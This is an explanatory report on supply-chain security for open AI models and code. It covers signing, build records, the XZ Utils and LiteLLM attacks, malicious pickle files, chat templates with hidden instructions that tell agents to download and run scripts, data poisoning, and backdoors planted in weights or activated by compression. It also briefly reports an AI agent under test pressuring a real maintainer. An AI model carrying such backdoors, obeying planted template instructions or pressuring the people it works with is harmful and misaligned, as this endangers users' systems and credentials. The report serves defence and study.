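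CoSAI also says that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious hub altering a model, but this is true only if recipients check the signature and know whose signature to expect. Otherwise the hub could remove the signature, or replace the files and sign them under another name.

Stolen keys are another weakness. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) describes the signing system Sigstore, which uses temporary keys tied to a person's login and records signatures in a public log. The producer then has no long-lived key for an attacker to steal. Someone who takes over the login could still sign a harmful file, although the real owner might notice the signature in the log.

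A signature's protection also depends on which files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through template files, which publishers often change after signing the weights. Signing the whole bundle and verifying it when the model runs would prevent the attack, but publishers on open hubs rarely do this. NVIDIA's signatures for models in its own catalogue, NGC, cover the weights, configuration files and tokenizers together.

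NVIDIA signs models just before publication. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its release, and a signature made at publication would then cover the altered file. CoSAI considers signing at both points worthwhile.

Compression causes a different problem, which gives *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) its title. The volunteer's compressed copy of Heron has different hashes from the original, so users cannot verify it with the maintainers' signature. CoSAI wants anyone who makes a derivative to sign it too, and describes chains of signatures that link a model to the ones it came from. Such a chain would show laptop users who made their copy and what that person claims to have made it from.

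### What the SLSA build levels add

A signature on Heron's weights would not show how the maintainers produced them. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for recording how someone built a piece of software. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*, the record identifies the build system, its instructions and settings, and the hashes of the components that went into the build. SLSA has three build levels above zero, and each makes the record harder to falsify:

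- At level 1, the producer supplies a record of the build. This helps people find mistakes, but the producer could easily forge it.
- At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record, so recipients can detect changes made after the build.
- At level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key out of reach of the build's own code. This makes it much harder to forge the record during the build.

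If Heron's maintainers treated fine-tuning as a build, their own notes on the run could give them level 1. Level 2 requires the build service to produce the record, so they could not reach it by signing those notes themselves. The record matters more for a model than for many ordinary programs. An outsider can rebuild some software and get an identical file, but repeating a training run can be expensive, and small numerical differences between machines can lead to different weights.

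Even a level 3 record cannot show that the inputs were sound. Suppose one of Heron's 40 contributors submits "repaired" programs that contain a hidden security hole. The bill of materials lists the dataset, the signature is valid, and the build record correctly identifies the run that used the dataset, but the model may have learned to write insecure code. Once someone finds the bad examples, the maintainers can use the bill of materials to work out which versions of Heron those examples affected and warn the volunteer.

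### Why provenance comes before tests of behaviour

Microsoft and NVIDIA put the signature check before behavioral testing. Help Net Security quotes the reason: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." Testing is still needed, because a well-documented model can be harmful.

Testing can miss a backdoor because testers can try only a small share of the possible inputs. If a backdoor responds to one in a million of the prompts a tester might write, 10,000 independent prompts have only about a 1% chance of including a trigger. The security company ProjectDiscovery showed that such a backdoor is practical. Its researchers used a public dataset and a rented processor to modify Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct so that, when it ran in a coding tool, it handed over a project's credentials after encountering the trigger.

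A valid signature from Alibaba would have distinguished the original from the modified copy without anyone having to guess the trigger. It would not have helped if Alibaba itself had published a model with a backdoor, so models still need testing after the provenance check.

A company also needs to know which file it has, and where the file came from, to tell whether a published safety test, a licence or a warning about a flaw applies to it.

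### How well public hubs document their models

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg collected data on 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. They found a model card for 67.04% of them, which leaves more than 600,000 without one. The median card had 238 words, and the shortest had 11 characters. Popular models may be better documented. *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites an earlier study that rated cards from 0 to 5 and found higher scores for the 1,000 most-downloaded models than for the 1,000 least-downloaded.

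Publishers can name a model's parent in a tag, and Laufer and colleagues used these tags to draw family trees. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 has 146 derivatives and spans five generations. The trees omit derivatives whose publishers did not name a parent. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads went to models at least two rounds of modification away from the original. An analyst of such a model has at least two earlier models to trace.

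Stated licences need checking too. Over 60% of the licences that publishers report are permissive, but this figure excludes models without a stated licence. Laufer and colleagues also found that derivative models tend to have more permissive licences than their parents, sometimes contrary to the parent's terms.

The tags are even less reliable for training data. The dataset publishers name most often is "imagefolder", a generic label for a folder of images that doesn't identify their source. For *Economies of Open Intelligence*, four people examined models by hand and, where necessary, searched papers and code repositories to check whether the training data was fully documented and public.

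CoSAI reports that NVIDIA has signed every one of its own models published in NGC since March 2025, but that is one large company's catalogue. For a hub where anyone can publish, the closest comparison is ordinary code. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found valid signatures on 33.27% of the code changes in its sample. The share fell to 9.65% after it excluded changes by bots and changes that GitHub signs automatically. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of a much larger collection of 5.87 billion changes. Neither study measured models, but the low figures suggest that most publishers will not sign their models just because the tools exist.

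When documentation is missing, analysts can look for evidence of a model's origins in the model itself. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) describes a tool that first compares the designs of two models without loading their weights, and can also compare patterns in the weights. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* applies it to NVIDIA's Nemotron family, in which some models use base weights from Alibaba's Qwen and others use weights from Meta or NVIDIA itself. Cisco was testing its own tool, so independent tests would be stronger evidence.

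Similar weights suggest that two models are related, but they do not by themselves show which came first or who made the changes. An inventory should therefore record whether a model's parent was confirmed by a signature, stated by the publisher or inferred from the weights.

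## Examining code contributions and how they are reviewed

An inventory records who can change a project's code and who checks each change. The analyst must then work out how that check could fail. In a typical open project, a contributor submits a change (a "pull request" on GitHub), a reviewer reads it, and a maintainer merges it into the source code. Later, a maintainer or an automated pipeline turns the source into a package and uploads it to a registry such as the Python Package Index (PyPI), where users download it. Code review covers only part of this process, so an attacker who can upload a package directly can bypass it.

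### How an attacker took over XZ Utils

Lasse Collin maintained the compression tool XZ Utils as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) uses emails and code changes to reconstruct how someone using the name Jia Tan gained control of it:

1. In October 2021, Tan sent the project a harmless patch. More followed, and they still look harmless in retrospect.
2. From April 2022, people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to hand over the project. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. Many of the email addresses behind the complaints have never turned up anywhere else, so the complainers were probably fakes.
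3. By the end of December 2022, Tan could merge changes directly. In March 2023, Tan published a release for the first time.
4. On 23 February 2024, Tan hid the backdoor's code in files that looked like samples for testing the tool.
5. The next day, Tan published version 5.6.0. Its release package contained a script that was missing from the public source code, and this script added the backdoor when someone built the program.
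6. Over the following weeks, Tan and another apparently fake person pressed Linux distributions to adopt the new version.

Both hiding places relied on normal practice. The project's notes had long explained that many test files had no readable source, and release packages often contain generated files that the source code lacks. The Intercept (2024) reports that Tan, as co-maintainer, could also add code without anyone's approval.

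The backdoor would have let the attacker run commands on affected Linux servers without logging in. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, the developer Andres Freund (2024) described finding it while investigating slow logins. A failed login on his machine took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He alerted the distributions on 28 March, 33 days after the backdoored release, which mostly pre-release versions of Linux had adopted by then.

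An earlier warning had come in the first days of March, when a tool that checks how programs use memory reported errors in the new version. The project left the investigation to Tan, who had caused the problem. Tan published a supposed fix that misled people about the cause, then quietly changed the backdoor to stop the errors.

An analyst who read Tan's early patches one by one would have found nothing wrong with them. Tan's growing rights in the project were easier to see. For an open AI project, the analyst should therefore list everyone who has gained the right to merge or publish in the past two years, along with who proposed them and whether anyone has met them.

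### Separating five kinds of code problem

Tan wrote harmful code and had the permissions needed to publish it. Other incidents that people call malicious code have different causes, and some involve no malice.

An attacker who steals a maintainer's account or publishing credential can release a harmful package without changing the source code, so reviewing the source would not reveal the attack.

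The harm may also come from a dependency, a separate package that the project needs. LiteLLM (2026) reported that in May 2026 attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages, including the AI company Mistral's client library. LiteLLM, which makes an open-source gateway that lets applications call models from many companies, was not affected because its own code did not use Mistral's library. A project that removes an unnecessary dependency no longer has to monitor it.

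Honest contributors can introduce security flaws too. In March 2026, LiteLLM disclosed that one of its logging functions could record users' secret keys in plain text, where administrators and others with access to the logs could read them. The flaw was accidental, but anyone who broke into the logs could have used the keys.

A change can also distort a result without causing an error. Suppose that Heron, the invented coding model, repairs 60 of 100 test programs, fails on 20 and gives no usable answer for the other 20. The evaluation script crashes on the unusable answers, so a contributor changes it to skip them. Heron's score rises from 60% (60/100) to 75% (60/80), although the model has not changed. A security scanner would not flag the change. The maintainers could catch the mistake by running the old and new scripts on the same model, because any difference in the score must then come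 from the script.

A real change to LiteLLM was similarly hard to notice. For six days in July 2026, it stopped some customers from reusing stored parts of earlier requests, and their daily spending rose two- to threefold. The answers stayed correct, so the only signs were higher bills and a drop in how often the system reused stored text.

Code can be correct and secure and still have licence problems. A contributor might copy a function into Heron from a research project whose licence forbids commercial use. A company that builds a product on Heron might then have no right to use that function. Tools that compare code with public projects can find exact copies, but they may miss a version with new variable names. Maintainers also need to ask contributors where their code came from.

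### Two attacks on LiteLLM in 2026

Attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM twice in seven months. The gateway is an attractive target because people often run it alongside their keys for AI services and cloud accounts.

The first attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used to check its own code. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, attackers redirected Trivy's version labels to a malicious release on 19 March 2026, which gave them a way into LiteLLM. On 24 March, they published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, although its public source code contained no malware. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports early findings that suggest the attackers uploaded the packages straight to PyPI, bypassing the company's normal release process.

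The packages searched for passwords and cloud keys. In one of them, the malware ran every time Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM. A bug also made it launch copies of itself until one user's computer ran out of memory, which led that user to the package. FutureSearch (2026), the company that first reported the attack to PyPI, saw that it was difficult to warn others because the owner's account closed the public warning on GitHub and hundreds of bots flooded the discussion.

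Accounts of the attack's reach differ. LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes and over 119,000 downloads. The longer period fits the download count better, because LiteLLM's normal traffic, which PyPI puts at about 1,700 installations a minute, would produce only 68,000 in 40 minutes. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* mentions a Google investigation that put the period at more than six hours, and says estimates of the damage also vary considerably. Downloads are a poor measure of victims because one company's automated systems may install the same package many times.

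After the first attack, LiteLLM built a new release pipeline with isolated environments and stronger checks. On 21 October 2026, that pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. It was available on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes.

Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports LiteLLM's first explanation of the attack. The attacker apparently used login tokens stolen from three engineers, using one account to change the pipeline and start the release, a second to approve it, and a third to delete records that investigators could have used. LiteLLM believed the tokens came from the logs of its internal gateway. It had seen the AI coding tool Claude Code sometimes include a user's GitHub token in a response, which the gateway could then log. LiteLLM later warned that some of its early statements were inaccurate or incomplete.

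The harm continued after the package was removed. Researchers at the security company Wiz saw the attacker testing cloud keys about four and a half hours after stealing them, partly to find out which gave access to AI models. People who had installed the package had to replace their keys as well as the software.

### When submissions outgrow the reviewers' time

Overwork made Collin easier to pressure, and an analyst can estimate whether another project is heading the same way. Suppose that Heron's reviewers have 20 hours a week, or 1,200 minutes:

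time per submission = 1,200 minutes / number of submissions

If reviewers have a total of 20 hours a week, they can spend 20 minutes on each of 60 submissions but only 10 minutes on each of 120. If they still spend 20 minutes on each, they finish only 60 of the 120, and the backlog grows by 60 a week. After ten weeks, 600 submissions are waiting, which would take another ten weeks to review even if no new ones arrived. Requiring two people to review each of the 120 would leave five minutes per review.

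Instead of spending the average time on every submission, the reviewers could give 25 minutes to each of the 30 that affect dependencies, releases or evaluation. That would take 750 minutes and leave five minutes for each of the other 90.

A sensible rule is to give extra time to any file that reviewers cannot read, whatever the contributor says it is for. Sorting submissions by length would be a mistake because short changes can also cause failures. In August 2026, a one-line change to LiteLLM contributed to crashes at a customer whose database connection had failed, and one process grew to 61 gigabytes of memory. Sorting by purpose can also fail, since many projects would have put Tan's test files in the group that gets a five-minute review.

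A backlog also gives outsiders a plausible reason to demand a new maintainer. An overloaded project is more likely to welcome an offer of help and has less time to check who is offering. Heron's maintainers could close submissions that nobody has time to review, or limit how many each contributor may have open. Both rules would turn away some good work, but they would make it easier to resist pressure to share publishing rights.

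### Contributions written by AI

Coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct code with little supervision, can increase the number of submissions without adding reviewers. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) describes a study by Siddiq and colleagues of more than 33,000 pull requests written by agents. The study found that proper review takes increasing human effort, especially for thorough security checks. The pull requests were a selected sample, so their number doesn't show what share of all contributions comes from agents. The study also measured how often projects accepted the changes and how long review took, but neither measure gives a defect rate.

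The evidence on quality is less direct. Vyskočil and colleagues cite a finding by Mukherjee and colleagues that security flaws accumulate as AI systems revise code over several rounds. A contributor who tells an agent to keep trying until the tests pass could therefore submit code that is less secure than the agent's first draft. Agents can also install dependencies on their own, so a reviewer should check any new packages as well as the new code.

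Projects could use AI to review these submissions, but AI reviewers have weaknesses too. In another study that Vyskočil and colleagues discuss, Bowers and colleagues found that systems of several coding agents were highly vulnerable to attack, and concluded that people must remain part of the review. But people get tired of checking, and Vyskočil and colleagues expect most developers who must approve every command an agent runs to eventually choose "allow all".

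AI may make it easier to earn a project's trust. In Defense One's *Attackers are targeting open-source AI just as Big Tech is embracing it* (2026), Rick Anthony, who manages Amazon's security scanner Inspector, says attackers use coding agents to build reasonable-looking contribution histories. He also expects attackers to give AI reviewers misleading evidence that harmful code is safe. The concern is plausible, although Amazon sells a defence against such attacks and Anthony gives no figures for how common they are. Tan took 14 months to get from a first patch to merging changes directly, and with agents one person might maintain many such identities at once. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent under test had pressured a real maintainer, who rejected the code.

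Open-source projects have adopted different rules on AI use. Gentoo, a Linux distribution, banned AI-written contributions in 2024. QEMU, which makes software for running virtual computers, adopted a similar ban in 2025 because contributors could not be sure of the code's copyright status. Fedora, another Linux distribution, decided in 2025 to allow AI help if contributors take responsibility for the result and disclose substantial use.

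A ban on AI-written code addresses the licence problem most directly, but reviewers often cannot tell whether AI wrote a contribution. Disclosure rules depend on contributors' honesty, so they will not stop someone like Tan. Requiring contributors to explain their changes is easier to enforce, because a reviewer can ask a question and judge the answer. An attacker could have an agent write that answer too, so this rule does more to reduce careless submissions than deliberate attacks.

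### Matching controls to failures

The table applies four common controls to the XZ and LiteLLM attacks.

| Control | XZ Utils, 2024 | LiteLLM, March 2026 | LiteLLM, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second reviewer | Might have stopped it by questioning the test files | No help, since the upload bypassed review | No help if the attacker controlled the approving account |
| Reproducible builds | Could have exposed the extra script | Could have exposed the altered package | Could have exposed the altered package |
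| Short-lived credentials | No help, since Tan had real publishing rights | Might have stopped the upload | No help, since the attacker used the real pipeline |
| Pinned dependencies | Protected users until they upgraded | Protected users until they upgraded | Protected users until they upgraded |

A second reviewer helps only if the two people are independent. XZ had two maintainers, but one of them was the attacker. A project can make stolen accounts less useful by requiring a physical security key for each approval, so that a copied login token is not enough. PyPI recommends such keys for maintainers' accounts and recommends that a person approve each release. The October attack suggests that approval by a person is weak protection without the keys.

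With a reproducible build, anyone can build a package from the same source and get an identical file. If the published package differs from an independent build, that is a reason to investigate. In October, the build record for LiteLLM's container image listed the source as "Berri-AI", while the real project is "BerriAI". A person might overlook that difference, but an automatic comparison with the real source could have caught it. Someone has to make the comparison before users install the package, though. Reproducible builds also don't reveal anything harmful in the source itself, because every honest builder would produce the same harmful file.

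Short-lived credentials give a thief less time to use them. PyPI's version, Trusted Publishers, gives an approved pipeline a temporary token for each release. In March, five days passed between the attack on Trivy and the first malicious LiteLLM package, so a temporary token stolen early in that period would probably have expired by then.

The protection is weaker if attackers can request new tokens. On 17 November 2026, someone published two malicious versions of Microsoft's agent-framework, a toolkit for building AI agents. PyPI blocked the first after 31 minutes, and the attacker uploaded the second two minutes later. According to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026), the malware tried to steal stored passwords and request new tokens from victims' cloud services, though nobody has confirmed that it obtained any tokens.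 Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder recommends deleting build environments after each job and blocking connections to unapproved addresses, so that malware can't send stolen secrets out.

The hijacking probably had few victims. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026) estimates about 150 downloads, based on a normal rate of 287 an hour. Adding the eight minutes when the second version was available brings the estimate to nearly 190. The package had far fewer users than LiteLLM, and PyPI responded sooner.

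Pinning means installing an exact, chosen version of a package instead of the newest one. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations during the March attack were unpinned. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were not affected because the image pinned its dependencies. A version number alone is not fully secure, as the redirected Trivy labels show, so PyPI advises projects to also record a hash of each package. Pinning does not help if the chosen version is already harmful.

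PyPI also suggests a "cooldown", a setting that refuses packages less than, for example, three days old. This would have protected users from all three attacks on AI packages, because PyPI removed the malicious releases within hours, but not from the XZ backdoor, which went unnoticed for 33 days. Waiting also delays fixes, and LiteLLM (2026) warns that attackers with AI agents can use a public security patch to work out how to exploit the flaw before users upgrade. Some update tools therefore let security fixes skip the cooldown. If everyone waited three days, fewer users would discover malware by chance, as they did in March, so registries would depend more on researchers who scan new packages.

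Reproducible builds, short-lived credentials and pinning do little against accidental security flaws, distorted evaluations or licence violations. A second reviewer may notice these problems, but not reliably in ten minutes. Heron's maintainers could have a security specialist review code that handles secret keys, rerun a fixed model whenever someone changes the evaluation script, and record the origin and licence of copied code. These checks all take time from the same 20 hours, so the maintainers should decide which must happen before a release and which can wait.

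## Examining data, weights and model files

Code review does not cover Heron's weights, its training data or the small files that accompany them, so these need separate checks. Attackers have already used model files and chat templates against people who download models, but most of what researchers know about poisoned data and backdoored weights comes from experiments.

### Model files that run code

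Publishers have often distributed models in pickle, a Python format for saving data. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and those instructions can start other programs. Loading an untrusted file can therefore run an attacker's code before the model produces any output.

*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository that posed as Alibaba's Qwen2 in March 2026. It contained no weights, only a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file that opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can send commands to the victim's computer. The repository had been online for three days and downloaded 108 times. heise online's *Hugging Face* covers similar files that the security company ReversingLabs found on the same platform and named nullifAI. Both cases are real attacks, though a download does not prove that anyone loaded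 the file.

The fake Qwen2 file was suspiciously small. Half a billion parameters at two bytes each take up about a gigabyte, roughly 100,000 times its size. But an attacker can avoid this mistake by adding the malicious instructions to a file with real weights.

Every scanner on Hugging Face had either reported "No issue" with the fake Qwen2 or not yet examined it. A better scanner would help with the missed detections, and holding back new files until scanning is complete would help with the delays. Measuring how often a scanner misses malicious files requires testing it on a set of files already known to be malicious, rather than relying on a single case. Even then, the result may understate the miss rate for new attacks, because an attacker can upload a file, see whether the scanners flag it and try again. Researchers at the security company F5 Labs, quoted by Help Net Security, say that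 scanning by a repository "should not be treated as a guarantee of safety".

A safer option is a format that cannot store such instructions. Safetensors, for example, stores only arrays of numbers and a short description of their names and shapes. Someone converting an old pickle file to safetensors may still have to load it once, and should do so on an isolated machine with no passwords on it. Converting the file also doesn't remove harmful behaviour in the weights, because safetensors stores the same weights.

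### Chat templates with hidden instructions

People who run models on their own computers often use GGUF, a format that puts the weights and settings into one file. The settings include the chat template, a small program that formats every message for the model. Someone who alters the template can give the model an instruction that the user never sees. The weights stay the same, so a test that uses the developer's original template would not detect the change.

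Pillar Security showed that an altered template can stay inactive until a user's message contains a chosen phrase. To see whether the method worked beyond one model, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe extended the tests to 18 models and four of the programs that run them, as described in Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation*.

Attackers used templates against the public in November 2026. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. It found five malicious models with a total of 2,428 downloads. Two of them came from an account called Mir2k, which prepared the attack in stages:

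1. On 14 and 16 November, the account published the models with a Windows trojan (a harmful program in disguise) after the end of the weights. The programs that run GGUF models ignore that part of the file, so the models worked normally.
2. On 26 November, it replaced the chat templates. The new ones contained a hidden instruction to begin every answer with a command that would unpack and start the trojan.
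3. Anyone who then copied and ran the command would have installed a program that could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and use the webcam.

An analyst who read the templates before 26 November would have found no attack in them. A project that has approved a model should therefore keep using the exact file it checked and inspect the template again before accepting an update.

Reports of the attack differ on how much the user had to do. HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, which supplies the dates, says the malware ran once an application loaded the new template. According to *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), chatting with the model was harmless unless the user ran the suggested command. The second account fits Düzgün's description, in which the model only prints the command. Despite the title of Düzgün's report, the 2,428 downloads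 are a poor estimate of the number of victims, because many people may have ignored the command and copies of the Mir2k models from before 26 November did not produce it.

The other three models came from a different account and targeted AI agents that can run commands themselves. Hidden text in the models' templates instructed the agent to download and run a script. This attack could spread more easily because it does not depend on a person copying a command. Düzgün could not establish what the script did.

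By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, found one of the models still available from Ollama, another source of models for personal computers, where it had 173 downloads. The file's hash matched the one in Düzgün's report.

Estimates of how common these templates are depend on what the investigator counts. *Canary*, a personal project, claims to have found 24 malicious templates in 185,000 GGUF models, with no false positives. It looks for templates that change a model's output without running any code, while Düzgün's five cases all involved an attempt to put a program on the user's machine. Neither count includes kinds of attack the investigator did not anticipate.

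The most direct check is to compare a template with the one from the model's developer and ask for an explanation of every difference. The analyst needs to read the template inside the downloaded file. Pillar Security's *LLM backdoors at the inference level* warns that an attacker can make a repository's web page display a clean template while the download contains a different one. Düzgün has also published GGUF Radar, a free tool that searches a GGUF file for suspicious instructions and hidden programs without running the model.

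### Loading code and familiar names

Some models need extra code before a program can load them, for example because their architecture is new. Publishers put this code in the repository beside the weights. Users may treat running this code as a setup step, although it can do anything that other software on their computer can do.

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. On 7 May, the security company HiddenLayer found an imitation on Hugging Face called Open-OSS/privacy-filter. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) says the attackers had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added a loading script that installed malware on Windows computers. The malware took screenshots and stole data from browsers and cryptocurrency wallets.

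The script fetched its next command from a public text-sharing site, so the attackers could replace the malware without changing the repository. A scan of the repository's files would not have included the program that did the damage. An analyst who read the script could still have noticed that it contacted an outside site and ran whatever came back, which a model doesn't need to do.

The imitation topped Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that investigators suspect the attackers inflated these numbers to make the repository look trustworthy. The investigators found six more repositories with a similar loader, most using the names of well-known model families such as Qwen and DeepSeek.

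OpenAI never lost control of its own name in this attack. A takeover, in which someone else acquires the original owner's name, is harder for users to notice. A model's address on a hub usually consists of the owner's name and the model's name. If the company behind Heron's base model closed its account and the hub let someone else register the old name, the new owner could publish different files at the same address. If Heron's training script downloads the base model by name, its next run would use those files, even though nobody misread a name or clicked on a suspicious link.

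In this situation, the maintainers can compare the download's hash with the one in their inventory and check whether the owner's account is newer than the model it supposedly published. The hash check is stronger because it works even if the attacker has taken over the original account. It cannot help someone who first downloads the model after the takeover and has no earlier hash to compare.

### Poisoned training data

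An attacker who cannot change a model's files may still be able to change its training data. Poisoning means planting examples in that data so that the model learns something the developer did not intend. Much of the data comes from public websites. Carlini and colleagues argued in 2023 that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the Wikipedia text that a model trains on.

Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would be an impractical amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion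 parameters from scratch. In the main comparison, each model was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest.

They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The aim was a model that wrote normally until it saw the trigger, then produced nonsense. They trained 72 models of different sizes, with different amounts of data and random starting points.

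Souly and colleagues measured the effect using perplexity, which expresses how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 50 means that each next token is on average as hard to guess as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. Perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

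The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens:

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 = 0.00016% of the largest model's training data

Under the older assumption that an attacker must poison 0.1% of the training data, the attack would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length. The result suggests that adding training data does not protect a model by diluting the poison. More data also gives attackers more places to plant poisoned documents.

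The study has important limits. Its backdoor made models produce gibberish, which is only a nuisance, and the researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pre-training. They did not test models above 13 billion parameters, or whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, the trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, and further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they have not demonstrated a complete attack on a finished model.

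The researchers produced a more harmful behaviour through fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Fine-tuning may also take fewer examples. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear needed only ten to make a model reliably write code with a serious security hole. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100. But she controlled the whole fine-tuning process, while an outside contributor would have to get the examples past a project's reviewers.

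Heron's reviewers would probably miss an attack of that size. A maintainer reads one in 50 of the contributed examples. If ten are poisoned and the maintainer chooses at random, the probability of reading at least one is

1 − (49/50)^10 ≈ 18%

With 250 poisoned examples, it would be over 99%. The maintainer would still have to recognise the problem, and a subtle security hole in a "repaired" program is much harder to spot than a page of gibberish. The maintainers could instead run a security scanner over every example, limit how many each contributor may supply, and search for repeated unusual phrases. They could also train Heron with and without a new contributor's examples and compare the code the two versions write.

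### Backdoors in finished weights

Someone can download a model's weights, train a backdoor into them and publish the result as an improved or smaller version, all without influencing the original developer's data. ProjectDiscovery demonstrated this with a credential-stealing version of Qwen2.5 that ran in OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI. According to Help Net Security, the researchers warned that "almost nothing you run today would notice" a backdoor of this kind.

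Running the model locally does not prevent this theft. Kaplan (2026), in *The Mole in the Model*, argues that many companies run Chinese models on their own computers to keep their data away from foreign servers, but then connect them to agents that can read files and use the internet. A backdoored model can send data out through those tools. The accompanying demonstration uses a version of Qwen with only half a billion parameters. According to the model card for *Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct-BD* (davidk-originhq), the leak does not appear in the chat window.

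An attacker can also limit the change to a small part of the model. Some recent models store part of what they have learned in large lookup tables. A short sequence of tokens selects entries from a table, and a number between 0 and 1, called a "gate", sets how strongly those entries affect the rest of the calculation. *BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker could insert a backdoor by changing only this memory.

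The researchers started with a small model of 14.2 million parameters that had to choose one of five tools. After the attack, it chose the attacker's tool in 96.6% of cases with the trigger and 0.1% of cases without it. When the researchers closed the gates around the trigger, the first rate fell to 0.32%. The trigger was still available elsewhere in the model's calculation, so the backdoor must have worked through the memory.

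They then attacked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next by changing 32.8 million of its 176 billion parameters (0.019%), all in the part that connects the memory to the rest of the model. (Help Net Security mistakenly gave this percentage for the small model.) The backdoor was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests from two standard test sets, HarmBench and AdvBench. They altered the model separately for each test set, and the table shows the share of requests that produced a harmful answer.

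| Model and input | HarmBench, 115 requests | AdvBench, 50 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Original, trigger | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Altered, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Altered, trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

An ordinary safety test without the trigger would have rated the altered model as safe as the original. A test of usefulness would not have helped much in detecting the change either. On 100 simple factual questions, one of the altered models got 84 right and the original got 87, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trigger failed in about half of the HarmBench cases, so the attack was less reliable than in the small model.

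A backdoor that removes refusals matters mainly to organisations that offer a model to others. Someone who runs an open model privately can remove its refusals without a trigger. But a company that put the altered Qwen into a public chatbot would let anyone who knew the trigger bypass the refusals the company had tested.

Fogel and colleagues also built a checker that compares the files with a list signed by the publisher. It accepted the original model and rejected the altered one. The comparison has to cover every file. The researchers left the lookup table unchanged, so checking only that table would have missed the attack.

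### Changes that appear after compression

Compression can weaken a model's refusals by accident, as in the invented case of the volunteer. It can also activate behaviour that someone planted on purpose. Suppose a compressed format keeps only one decimal place. Weights of 0.36 and 0.44 both become 0.4, so two models that behave differently at full precision can become identical when compressed. An attacker can use this to publish a model that passes its tests at full precision but misbehaves once compressed. Researchers have built such models in the laboratory.

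The person who compresses the model may be honest, and the original publisher's signature would be valid. An analyst can look for the problem by giving both versions the same test requests and reading the answers that differ. This works well if the harmful behaviour appears in ordinary use, but it can miss behaviour that also needs a trigger. Compression methods round differently, so a good result for one compressed version does not show that the others are safe. Heron's maintainers should test every version they publish or recommend.

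### Traits passed on through generated data

Developers increasingly train one model (the "student") on text written by another (the "teacher"). The student can copy obvious faults from the teacher, such as insecure code, and reviewers can look for those in the text. In experiments, students have also acquired a teacher's preference from data that never mentions it, such as lists of numbers. The effect seems to depend on both models starting from the same or a very similar model. One explanation is that imitating even unrelated output moves the student's weights toward the teacher's.

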